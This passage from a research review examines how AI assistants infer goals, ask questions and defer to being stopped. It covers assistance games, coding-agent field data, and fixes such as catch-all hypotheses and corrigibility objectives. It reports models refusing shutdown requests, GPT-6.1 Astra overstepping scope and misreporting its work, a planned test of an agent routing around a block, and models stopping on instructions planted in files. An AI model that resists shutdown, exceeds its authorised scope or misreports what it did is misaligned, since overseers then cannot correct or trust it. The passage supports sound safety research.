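CLIPS, the table-setting assistant from the first section, avoids some of these problems because its list of goals is short and fixed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model the person as someone who plans for both players and then puts part of the plan into words. In a puzzle with four possible goals and in the simulated household, CLIPS inferred goals more accurately and gave more useful help than either GPT-4V or a method that took instructions literally. Its inferences also closely matched those of human raters.

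Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also designed CLIPS to infer a person's goal only from what the person does and says, not from its own behaviour. Otherwise, an assistant that has stood still so far might infer that the person wants something it can't help with. A language model that scores goals by reading a whole transcript doesn't have this safeguard built in.

Even good beliefs about the goal don't give CLIPS a reason to ask questions. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals, using a shortcut called Q_MDP. This shortcut in effect assumes that the assistant will know the true goal right after its next move, and an assistant that expects to learn the goal anyway won't accept a penalty for asking. In the file example, it would value waiting one step at 8, less any penalty for delay, and deleting at 6. It would wait, and could keep waiting for information that it had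 no plan to get.

The Minecraft assistant in *AssistanceZero* also learned to help within a fixed goal space, so there was no proposer that could leave out the house the player wanted to build. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues write that existing assistance-game solvers, including this one, can't be applied to goals expressed in natural language.

### What these experiments leave untested

None of these experiments includes an order to stop that conflicts with the assistant's plan. The closest case is REVOIR's question-answering task, where the user can correct an answer. The assistant then tries again at something both sides want, so accepting a correction never means abandoning the task. The simulated people in the kitchen only answer questions.

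The researchers also never deliberately left the true goal off the list to see what the assistant would do. The multiple-choice test with candidates written by a language model comes closest, but it ended once an answer was chosen, and nobody could object to the choice.

The stakes were also low. In REVOIR's game, the reward for a finished task is never below zero, so a veto would prevent no harm and Δ would be zero. REVOIR asks questions because the replies help it choose a better answer. The game's definition allows a penalty for a wrong action, but the experiments penalized only questions or long messages.

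Real people took part mainly as judges. Nine people at a university read logged REVOIR and ReAct conversations and said whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 conversations. But the simulated user accepted seven of the 15 answers that people would have rejected, and people would have accepted ten of the 18 answers that it rejected. The numbers are small, but they suggest that simulated users are least reliable at predicting when a person would object, and a test of deference depends most on that prediction.

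### An experiment on being stopped

A direct test could use the file example, with copies of realistic folders so that no mistake is permanent. The experimenters would give each participant a reason to keep one folder, have the assistant propose to delete it, and vary the goal list across three conditions. In the first, the list includes the reason at its normal weight. In the second, the experimenters cut the reason's weight to 1%. In the third, a filter removes the reason and any rewording of it each time the proposer runs.

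The earlier calculations for a person who is probably reliable but might be careless predict that an assistant that acts on its beliefs about goals will ask only in the first condition. Δ is 1.6 in that condition, where the reason has its usual 10% probability, and slightly negative in the other two. The first condition is also the only one in which a single "stop" should convince the assistant that deletion is probably harmful.

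If an assistant asks equally often in all three conditions, its caution must come from another source, such as its training or an instruction to confirm. That caution might still make the assistant safer, but the assistance-game argument wouldn't explain it. The planner could also pick up the reason missing from the list directly from the conversation, so some runs should let it see only the list. Detecting a fall in asking from 90% to 70% of conversations would require about 60 conversations per condition.

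In half the conversations, the participant would say "stop" without explaining why. The software would enforce the order in some of these conversations and leave the assistant free to ignore it in others. The assistant would also have a second tool that could delete the folder, so the experimenters could see whether it looked for a way around a block. They would record its goal weights before and after the order, whether it tried again, and what the participant would have lost. They could then answer the three questions about deference separately: whether deferring looked best to the assistant, whether it was good for the person, and whether the assistant drew the right conclusion from being stopped.

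Experiments should also vary the value of the folder, from files whose loss would be a minor inconvenience to the only copy of a year's data, while keeping the probability of each goal the same. An assistant that weighs consequences would ask more often as the possible loss grows, while one that acts on the most likely goal would not.

Finally, the same participants should return for several sessions with an assistant that remembers them. If the assistant has attributed their earlier objections to carelessness, it is likely to ask them less and less often, even if every objection was right.

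## How ordinary language-model agents ask and stop

A typical coding agent is a language model running in a loop. It reads its instructions, the conversation and the result of its last action, then writes either a message to the user or a command for the surrounding software to run. Like most agents in everyday use, it keeps no list of possible goals, so it doesn't assign them probabilities or choose the action with the highest expected value across them.

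The off-switch proof doesn't apply directly to an ordinary language-model agent, because the agent never calculates Δ, the value of deferring. If it asks before deleting the research group's old files, it does so because of its training or instructions.

Training could indirectly teach an agent to ask when an assistance-game agent would. Suppose a developer trained an agent on thousands of simulated users with different hidden goals and rewarded it for satisfying each of them. The agent would earn the most reward by asking whenever an answer was worth more than the interruption, as an assistant with a correct belief about the user's goals would. It might learn this habit without ever listing a goal. But the habit would be reliable only in situations similar to its training, and only if the reward had counted the harm of an unwanted deletion. Training that mainly rewards finished tasks could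 teach the agent to continue without asking.

### How often coding agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The study divides sessions into turns, which end when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. In 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It also asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in around 9%.

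By contrast, an independent study, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), found that users interrupted Claude more often than it stopped to ask. The study collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, about 69% of the data, Claude stopped to ask in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%.

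Baumann and colleagues call the low rate of asking surprising. The two samples cover different users and mostly different months, and the studies may not have counted the same things as questions. Anthropic was measuring its own product, which it trains to ask clarifying questions. It had Claude classify the sessions because privacy rules prevented staff from reading them. The 3% figure is independent of Anthropic's measurements, but it describes early adopters working on public code.

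A rate of 3% isn't necessarily too low. Users in the *SWE-chat* sessions pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. If a question at the start would have prevented all of these objections, a user would face either a question every time or a correction 46% of the time. Asking first would then be better only if a correction burdened her more than about 2.2 times as much as a question. The threshold is higher in practice, because a question about goals wouldn't prevent an ordinary bug. Working first and accepting corrections may therefore suit a user well, as long as she can undo the changes.

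The reasons for stopping are also more varied than in the off-switch game. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions, and these were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
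| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the last reason in Claude's column, requesting approval (11%), closely matches deference. If that share also held in the *SWE-chat* sessions, Claude would request approval in about one turn in 300.

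In the off-switch game, a rational person stops an action only because it would be bad for her. The right-hand columns show that at least 31% of interruptions came from users who were tired of waiting, already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. An assistant that took every interruption as evidence against its plan would misread many of them.

### Permission prompts and office agents

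Much of the deference in Claude Code comes from the software around the model. By default, the user must approve each action before it runs. This is full deference, and it doesn't depend on whether the model would have asked.

Users turn off manual approval more often as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without it in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Since experienced users also interrupt more, Anthropic suggests that they have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed.

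Watching works less well when an action is quick and permanent. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data and about 20 seconds in *SWE-chat*, but a command to delete a folder can finish in less than a second. A user who sees the command appear may be too late to stop it. She would have to foresee the deletion or rely on the agent to ask first.

Evidence about office agents is less direct. Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending an email) from agents that other companies had built on Claude. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, while business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most. Anthropic couldn't group the calls into sessions, so it estimated how often a person was involved instead of how often the agent asked.

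A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. These estimates are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Involvement is also a weaker condition than deference, since someone can take part in a conversation without having a chance to veto the next action.

Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But if each call independently had that chance, an agent that made 100 calls would make at least one irreversible call about 55% of the time.

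### Instructions to stop and limits on scope

Obeying an order to stop is a separate behaviour from asking a question, and researchers have tested it directly. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models shutdown requests during recorded coding work. Across 63,000 trials, they found non-compliance rates of 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% in three settings, with a high of 11.7% for one model in one setting. The rates were lowest when the stated reason was that the team had cancelled the task, and usually higher when the models couldn't verify the sender, reaching 47.5% for one model.

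Agents can also overstep the limits of a task, a problem that contributed to OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. It also wasn't always honest about what it had done, which further weakens oversight because a user can't object to an action she doesn't know about.

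Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra improved on laziness but fell short on safety. In an assistance game, the assistant would weigh the burden of asking against the possible harm of each action. OpenAI instead has to train a general tendency into the model and test whether the balance is right.

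That balance has changed from one model to the next. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in its released version, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI says it changed Astra's training, from the initial data to how it graded the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. GPT-6.1 Astra then did worse than its predecessor at staying within scope. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, and a score of zero on one test can't rule out failures in other situations. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after shelving the earlier version.

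### Why behaviour doesn't reveal its cause

These observations show that asking and stopping vary with the task, the wording and the model's training, but they don't show whether uncertainty about goals affects either behavior.

The low rate of non-compliance with shutdown requests that gave cancellation as the reason fits three explanations. The agent might weigh the person's goals and stop because finishing the work no longer helps her. It might be trained to obey every stop order. Or it might aim only to complete its assigned task, which no longer exists.

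The increase in questions on complex tasks also has more than one possible explanation. Anthropic suggests that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may ask at the wrong moments and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the results. Complex tasks may also involve more decisions per turn. With twice as many decisions, Claude would ask about twice as often per turn even if it were no more likely to ask about each one. In experiments by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, agents asked less when they reasoned more, so more thought doesn't necessarily lead to more questions.

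Biyani and colleagues classified the reasons that models gave for not stopping, such as doubts about the request or a wish to finish the task, but caution that these stated reasons don't establish the underlying motive.

Even a large effect of training doesn't show how the training worked. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra better understands what users intend, which might have helped it stay within scope. Training that penalised out-of-scope actions could also have lowered the failure rate on OpenAI's test, without changing how the model understood users.

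To separate these explanations, researchers would need a controlled experiment like the one proposed in the previous section. An ordinary agent has no goal list to edit, so they would vary whether the person's messages left one plausible goal or several. If the agent asked more both when several goals were plausible and when more was at stake, it would be behaving as if it weighed goals and consequences. Field data can't provide this comparison, because users choose their own tasks and settings.

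### Whether trained deference is sturdier or weaker

Deference that doesn't depend on a goal posterior avoids several of the failures described earlier. An agent trained to ask before deleting any folder will ask regardless of whether the probability that the person needs reproducible results is 10%, 0.1% or zero. It will ask even if she needs the files for a reason no proposer would have generated, such as a lawsuit.

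The habit also need not fade as the agent learns about her. Growing confidence and needless refusals both lower Δ, but a fixed habit depends only on the type of action.

However, such a habit is not tied to the harm it is meant to prevent. If the agent moves the files to a temporary folder that the server empties every night, the person still loses her data, but the agent hasn't issued a delete command and may not recognise that it should ask. An assistant that calculated the consequences would find the same Δ for moving the files as for deleting them, provided that the reproducibility goal was on its list. The habit could also make the agent ask constantly about worthless files, which would give users a reason to turn the questions off.

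A model trained to stop when asked can also stop for the wrong source. When Biyani and colleagues planted shutdown requests in files and query results that models read during their work, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 and Qwen 3.8 27B for none. The models had no way to verify the requests, and a line of text in a data file may be no evidence of what the person wants. If a model stops whenever it reads an instruction to stop, anyone who can edit the files it reads can stop it.

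Developers can also inspect less of an ordinary agent. They can read an explicit assistant's goal list, see that reproducibility is missing and calculate how Δ would change if they added it, whereas they have to infer an ordinary agent's tendencies from samples of its behaviour. The decline in scope-keeping between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that further training can change those tendencies.

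But an explicit goal list doesn't necessarily make deference more stable. If a language model writes and scores the goals, new training or different wording can change the goals and their scores too. If a developer replaced the model behind the filing assistant, the new model might not list reproducibility, and the assistant would lose its reason to ask even though no one had changed the decision rule.

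## Ways to keep deference when the goal list cannot be trusted

The filing assistant bases all its calculations about a deletion on its list of goals, so it can't use them to detect that "keep results reproducible" is missing. A repair has to add something from outside the list. Designers could reserve some probability for goals nobody wrote down, measure how often lists have failed before, make the assistant cautious about its own figures, train a better model to produce those figures, or require the assistant to defer regardless of the figures.

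### An entry for "none of these"

A catch-all hypothesis is an entry that stands for every goal the proposer didn't write. Suppose the assistant with the short list gives 5% to "none of these" and assumes that deleting the files would then be worth −20:

| Goal | Probability | Value of deleting | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free disk space | 0.74 | +10 | +7.39 |
| Cut costs | 0.21 | +5 | +1.06 |
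| None of these | 0.05 | −20 | −1.00 |

The incentive to defer, Δ, rises from 0 to 1.0, and deferring stays worthwhile until the person's error rate reaches about 11%. The assistant only needs to know that the person might object, and it can defer without knowing her reasons.

But someone has to choose the 5% and the −20. If the person never errs, Δ is the product of the two, so designers can get almost any amount of deference by adjusting them, and the result mostly reflects how cautious they chose to be. With the −20 unchanged, a reserve of 0.5% gives a Δ of 0.1, and a reserve of 20% gives 4.

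A single value for the entry can also hide differences among the unlisted goals. Suppose deletion would be worth +10 under three quarters of them and −20 under the rest. An entry with the average value of +2.5 leaves Δ at zero, but splitting the entry into those two groups gives a Δ of 0.25. So designers need to estimate how often an unlisted goal would make the action harmful, and how harmful, instead of an average.

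*A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events* (2013) offers a way to choose the value. It assumes that a decision is worth as much after an unforeseen event as after similar foreseen ones, so a careful decision-maker inflates the probabilities of the foreseen events. This works well on the full list. An unlisted lawsuit resembles the reproducibility goal, so part of the reserve gets a value of −20. But on the short list, every foreseen goal favours deletion, so the reserve also gets a positive value and Δ stays at zero.

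The assistant also needs a likelihood for the entry, meaning how probable the person's words would be if her goal weren't listed. GOOD gets this likelihood for its "Unspecified" goal through role-play. *Intelligent prospector v2.0* (2024), which plans where to drill for minerals, uses a null hypothesis that assumes as little structure underground as possible. A long series of observations can be extremely improbable even under the true hypothesis, so a low probability alone doesn't show that the list is wrong. The planner therefore compares the null hypothesis with the geologists' own hypotheses as results come in. If the results rule out every hypothesis on the list, the planner should add new ones.

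However, a vague alternative loses probability to any listed goal that fits the evidence. Suppose each of the person's remarks about the crowded server is twice as probable under the listed goals as under "none of these". After three remarks, the reserve has fallen from 5% to 0.7% and Δ to 0.13. After ten, Δ is 0.001, even though she may still need the raw data.

The assistant could avoid some of this by treating "she has an objection that isn't listed" as a separate yes-or-no question instead of as an alternative to the other goals. Complaints about disk space are about equally likely whether or not she has such an objection, so they would leave the 5% unchanged. Similarly, separate preferences worked better than whole profiles in REVOIR's kitchen.

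A cruder solution is to set a floor on the reserve. If the reserve can never fall below 5%, Δ never falls below 1.0. This partly answers Yudkowsky's point that an assistant stops asking once it expects no more useful evidence, because this assistant always expects some. But unless asking carries a penalty above 1.0, it will still ask about the hundredth folder after 99 approvals. The floor also breaks the martingale property, because at the floor an answer can raise the reserve but not lower it. The assistant can therefore predict that asking will, on average, make deletion look more harmful.

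Designers could instead tie the reserve to the assistant's experience. Suppose the assistant starts as if it had met one unlisted objection in 20 decisions, and then keeps count. After n more decisions without one, the reserve is 1/(20 + n) and Δ is 20/(20 + n). With a penalty of 0.5 for asking, the assistant stops asking after about 20 approvals, and with a penalty of 0.1 after about 180. However, it learns about objections mainly by asking, so once it stops it may never find out that the count was too low. Twenty approvals to delete scratch files are also poor evidence about whether it may delete the only copy of a year's data.

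Decision theorists have also studied agents that keep no reserve and change their minds when surprised. *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (2022) describes a hypothesis-testing model in which an agent uses one prior until it sees an event whose probability under that prior was below a set threshold. The agent then switches to whichever prior best combines initial plausibility with a good explanation of the event. With the short list, the assistant in the earlier illustration gave two "stop"s in a row a probability of only 0.9%. If the threshold were 1%, the second "stop" would make it abandon the list instead of deciding that the person was careless. But the replacement priors have to exist already. The method also gives the assistant no reason to ask before acting, and an assistant that deletes without asking may hear the objection too late.

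### Setting the threshold from past cases

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces the designers' guess with a record of past mistakes. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that plan with a language model. In one example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one.

The method first needs a calibration set of N past situations in which someone has marked the right next step. It then works as follows:

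1. In each situation, a language model writes four possible next steps, A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model picks a letter, and its probability for each letter becomes that option's score.
3. For each calibration case, the designers record one minus the score of the right option. They sort these numbers from lowest to highest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the failure rate they will accept. Call it q.
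4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q.
5. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

With 400 cases and an ε of 15%, q is the 341st number. The options the robot keeps are guaranteed to include the right one with probability at least 1 − ε. If the person always chooses correctly when asked, the robot also decides correctly with at least that probability. This guarantee averages over possible calibration sets, so Ren and colleagues use a stricter version that holds for 99% of the sets they might have drawn.

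The scores don't have to be accurate, because a bad scorer makes the robot keep more options and ask more often. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, the robot still met its 85% target but needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the original model. In an assistance game, however, an overconfident scorer lowers Δ and makes the assistant ask less.

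Option E also extends the guarantee to unlisted options. When all four written options are wrong, E is the right answer, so past cases like this help determine how low the threshold must be. If the robot keeps E and the person chooses it, she tells the robot what to do instead.

The method worked on real robots. In a food-sorting task with a target of 75%, the robot had the right plan in 76% of trials and completed the task in 74%. It asked for help at 58% of steps, and without help it completed the task in 38% of trials. The person's preferences were simulated, and the help was always faithful.

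The guarantee is of limited use for deference because a success rate counts every error equally, whatever the stakes. Suppose nine people in ten want an old folder deleted, and the scorer always gives "delete" 0.9 and "keep" 0.1. With a target of 85%, q is 0.1, so only "delete" remains on the list and the assistant never asks anyone. It meets the guarantee but acts against the wishes of every person who would have refused. With a target of 95%, q is 0.9, so both options remain and the assistant asks everyone. Designers could set a separate target for people who would refuse, but they would need enough examples of such people to calibrate it.

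New cases must also resemble the ones used for calibration. Ren and colleagues assume that all cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. Conformal prediction in general needs only exchangeability, which means the order of the cases, including the new one, carries no information. Calibrating an assistant on personal laptops and then using it on a laboratory server would violate both conditions.

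An agent's actions cause a further problem because they change the situations it meets next. Ren and colleagues deal with this by calibrating on whole sequences of steps and giving each sequence the lowest score among its correct steps. The sequences must still come from a stable distribution. The guarantee does not cover human error, which Ren and colleagues leave to future work.

Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) use a similar threshold in *ReDAct*, where an agent passes uncertain decisions to a larger language model instead of a person. They set the threshold to produce a chosen number of calls to the larger model, so it doesn't guarantee success. On simulated tasks, handing over about 15% of decisions was enough to match the larger model's performance. But this isn't deference in the sense used here, because no person can veto the action, and the larger model may overlook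 the same goals as the agent.

Their results do help show how well a language model's uncertainty reveals its mistakes. Piatrashyn and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps as right or wrong. When a wrong step was compared with a right one, their best uncertainty measure was higher for the wrong step about 71% of the time, against 50% by chance. An assistant that asked a person only when this measure was high would still make many confident mistakes. Piatrashyn and colleagues also point out that Ren and colleagues' method has to score every possible action, which can be impractical when there are many.

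### Caution over a range of beliefs

An assistant that doesn't know the right probabilities can hold a range of them. Under a common cautious rule, it then rates each move by its lowest expected value in the range and picks the move with the highest rating.

Here is how that works in the file example if the assistant knows only upper limits for the chance of harm and for the person's error rate. A good deletion is worth 8.89 on average and a harmful one −20. The middle columns give the lowest expected value of each move:

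| Chance of harm, at most | Error rate, at most | Delete at once | Defer | Switch off | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 6.0 | 8.0 | 0 | Defer |
| 10% | 30% | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0 | Delete |
| 50% | 0% | −5.6 | 4.4 | 0 | Defer |
| 50% | 35% | −5.6 | −0.6 | 0 | Switch off |

In the first row, the range might include beliefs that leave out the reproducibility goal, but they don't affect the choice, because the rule uses only the worst case. This makes the assistant more robust to a short list, provided some belief in the range allows for the harm.

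But the assistant is equally pessimistic about the person. In the second row, it deletes without asking because she might make too many mistakes. In the fourth row, it switches itself off without making a proposal. The worst-case rule therefore produces deference only when the assistant doubts its plan enough and trusts the person enough.

Freezing is harmless when it only means leaving some files alone, but it may be harmful when the assistant is driving a car. Designers also still have to choose the upper limits, so the rule doesn't remove the guesswork in the catch-all entry. If they allow for arbitrarily large harms at a fixed probability, the assistant will never act without approval, and if the person could wrongly approve, it will stop proposing anything.

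A different approach leaves some options unranked. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a person who can't distinguish between two options when their values are close. Deferring to her could then lead to either option, so the value of deferring is a pair of numbers instead of one.

When an assistant has incomplete preferences, it may assign deferring two values instead of one. Under a strict criterion, deferring is optimal if the lower value is at least as high as the value of the best alternative. Under a permissive criterion, it is optimal if the higher value is. Suppose deleting at once is worth 6 and deferring is worth 5.5 or 7. The permissive criterion supports deferring. Under the strict one, neither option beats the other, so the assistant needs a default. If the default is to ask,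 incomplete preferences protect deference. If it is to do nothing, the assistant neither asks nor deletes, and if it is to act, the assistant deletes without asking.

The person's preferences may also be incomplete. Someone who cares about both disk space and reproducibility may have no settled view about an old folder. If the assistant insists on a yes or no, she might say yes on Monday and no on Thursday. Benavoli and colleagues show that such reversals make her look error-prone. In the file example with the full list, the assistant no longer has a reason to ask her once her apparent error rate exceeds 20%. Letting her answer "I can't rank these" avoids this false evidence of error.

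Approximate beliefs may be good enough for this kind of assistant. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot received 30 noisy comparisons from a person and then decided whether to defer. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred. Three robots that approximated the full posterior in different ways made similar decisions. But the robots could represent all the preference functions used in the simulations, so the study didn't test what happens when a robot can't represent the person's true goal. It also didn't involve a language model.

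### Training a better predictor

Developers could try to improve the probabilities themselves instead of adjusting the decision rule. The research organisation LawZero has proposed Scientist AI, a system that would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's main component, the Predictor, which would assign probabilities to statements in ordinary language.

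The training objective's single best solution is the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset and a broad prior. An earlier paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describes the ideal as an average of the predictions of every possible theory, weighted by each theory's posterior probability. Nobody can list all the theories, so a neural network has to learn to approximate the average.

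The Predictor can answer a question directly or through explanations. In the second case, a component called the Explainer proposes relevant statements, the Predictor estimates how probable they are, and the system averages over the possibilities. The objective penalises contradictions among these probabilities, so it would discourage ones like the filing assistant's two estimates of harm, 2% and 10%. Potash based the test of current models on this part of the proposal.

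Training also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers, so it gives the Predictor no incentive to understate the risk of deleting files. A system rewarded for finished clean-ups might learn to do that.

Consistency alone doesn't restore a missing goal. On the short list, both ways of estimating the chance of harm could give zero, which would make Δ zero too.

The full objective requires more than consistency. Because the Explainer's statements can be false, the Predictor also has to estimate the chance of harm if the person wants neither disk space nor lower costs. This estimate acts as a catch-all entry whose weight comes from training data instead of a designer's guess. A Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would allow for reasons the Explainer never mentioned.

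How close a real Predictor would come depends on several assumptions. Bengio and colleagues require the class of possible models to include a correct one, which they consider reasonable because their models can use language, mathematics and computer code of any length. They also assume "semantic coverage", which means the Predictor doesn't confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data justify it. A filing assistant would need something similar for its user's goals. Bengio and colleagues support semantic coverage with informal arguments and suggest testing it, for example by checking whether answers stay the same when questions are paraphrased or translated.

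If training does converge on the posterior, unjustified confidence provably becomes rare. At one setting of the definition, a 2% estimate of harm counts as unjustified confidence if the posterior puts the probability above 5%. But the result concerns the share of all queries that fail, so the failures could still include a query about an unusual person's reason for keeping a folder.

Bengio and colleagues' main safety theorem addresses a different danger, a Predictor that understates harm in a coordinated way across many queries. The theorem does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and overlooking someone's need for raw data would usually be such a mistake. They recommend conservative margins and withholding an answer when the predicted risk is too high. The software could then ask the person, although designers would again have to choose the threshold. The paper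 sets out requirements for the system and reports no experiments with a trained Predictor.

### Deference as a separate priority

The remaining approach does not rely on beliefs about goals to produce deference. For the shutdown problem, Benavoli and colleagues propose giving an order to shut down strict priority over the task, so that no gain on the task could justify evading it. The term "non-Archimedean" in their title means that no multiple of the lesser value adds up to the greater one. The rule applies once someone gives the order, but it doesn't make the assistant ask before it acts.

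Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends the idea to asking. "Corrigible" means open to correction and shutdown. Nayebi's assistant has five objectives, in order of priority:

1. wait for the person's approval;
2. keep the off switch working;
3. tell the truth;
4. avoid actions that close off future options;
5. do the task well.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of these objectives, with gaps between the weights large enough to enforce their order. In the file example, where task values lie between −20 and +20, the weights could be 84, 43, 42, 41 and 1. Waiting scores +84 on the first objective and acting scores −84, a difference of 168. Truthfulness, caution and the task can together favour acting by at most 84 + 41 + 40, or 165. The assistant therefore waits, even if every goal on its list favours deletion.

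Theorem 1 shows that in one round of the partially observable off-switch game, every optimal policy waits for approval whenever it can, preserves the switch, tells the truth and minimises its impact, all with priority over the task. The waiting follows almost directly from the reward for it. But the result also holds whatever each player can see and however often the person makes mistakes. In the original game, either limited observation or human error could remove the incentive to defer.

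Waiting doesn't ensure that the person benefits. Nayebi proves that an assistant can be fully corrigible and still do harm on average. To rule this out, he assumes that the person stops every action that looks worse than shutdown given what she knows, and that shutting down is at least harmless on average. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover someone who approves everything.

Theorem 3 covers many rounds, assistants that create other assistants, and imperfectly learned objectives. It gives an upper bound on the probability that the assistant will ever act without approval, lie or take an irreversible step. This bound grows in proportion to the errors in the learned objectives and in planning.

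The theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any possible history, which is a much more restrictive condition than the mean-squared error in the abstract suggests. Average performance on a test set can't establish this limit for a language model.

The theorem also requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that includes the four safety weights, where γ is the discount factor. Caution has the smallest of these weights, and its margin is always less than that weight. Nayebi's other conditions make the total more than 4.5 times the caution weight. These conditions can all hold only if γ is below 0.1, so the next round must count for less than a tenth as much as the current one. Larger weights don't help, because the total grows with them. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover an assistant that plans far ahead, although Theorem 1 could still apply to one that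 judges each action by itself.

Nayebi suggests ways to build the five objectives from existing language-model tools, such as using tests of factual accuracy for the truthfulness objective. The main text reports no experiments with the combined system. He says longer tasks and open-ended actions, such as writing code, are still unsolved problems.

A more basic objection is that this approach gives up the original appeal of assistance games, in which the assistant asks because it is uncertain about the goal. Nayebi's assistant asks and waits before every action, even when little is at stake, and people may turn off these requests or stop reading them.

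When the goal list omits the crucial goal, uncertainty gives the assistant no reason to ask, so setting permission rules independently of the list gives up nothing in that case. The list can still help the assistant decide what to propose, even if it no longer determines whether the assistant needs permission.

Designers could also combine the two approaches by requiring approval for irreversible actions and using Δ to decide about the rest. Irreversible actions were rare in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, so there might be few compulsory requests. It is also easier to check whether a server keeps backups than whether a list of goals contains everything a person might want. The person would still need enough information to recognise the harm when a request arrived.
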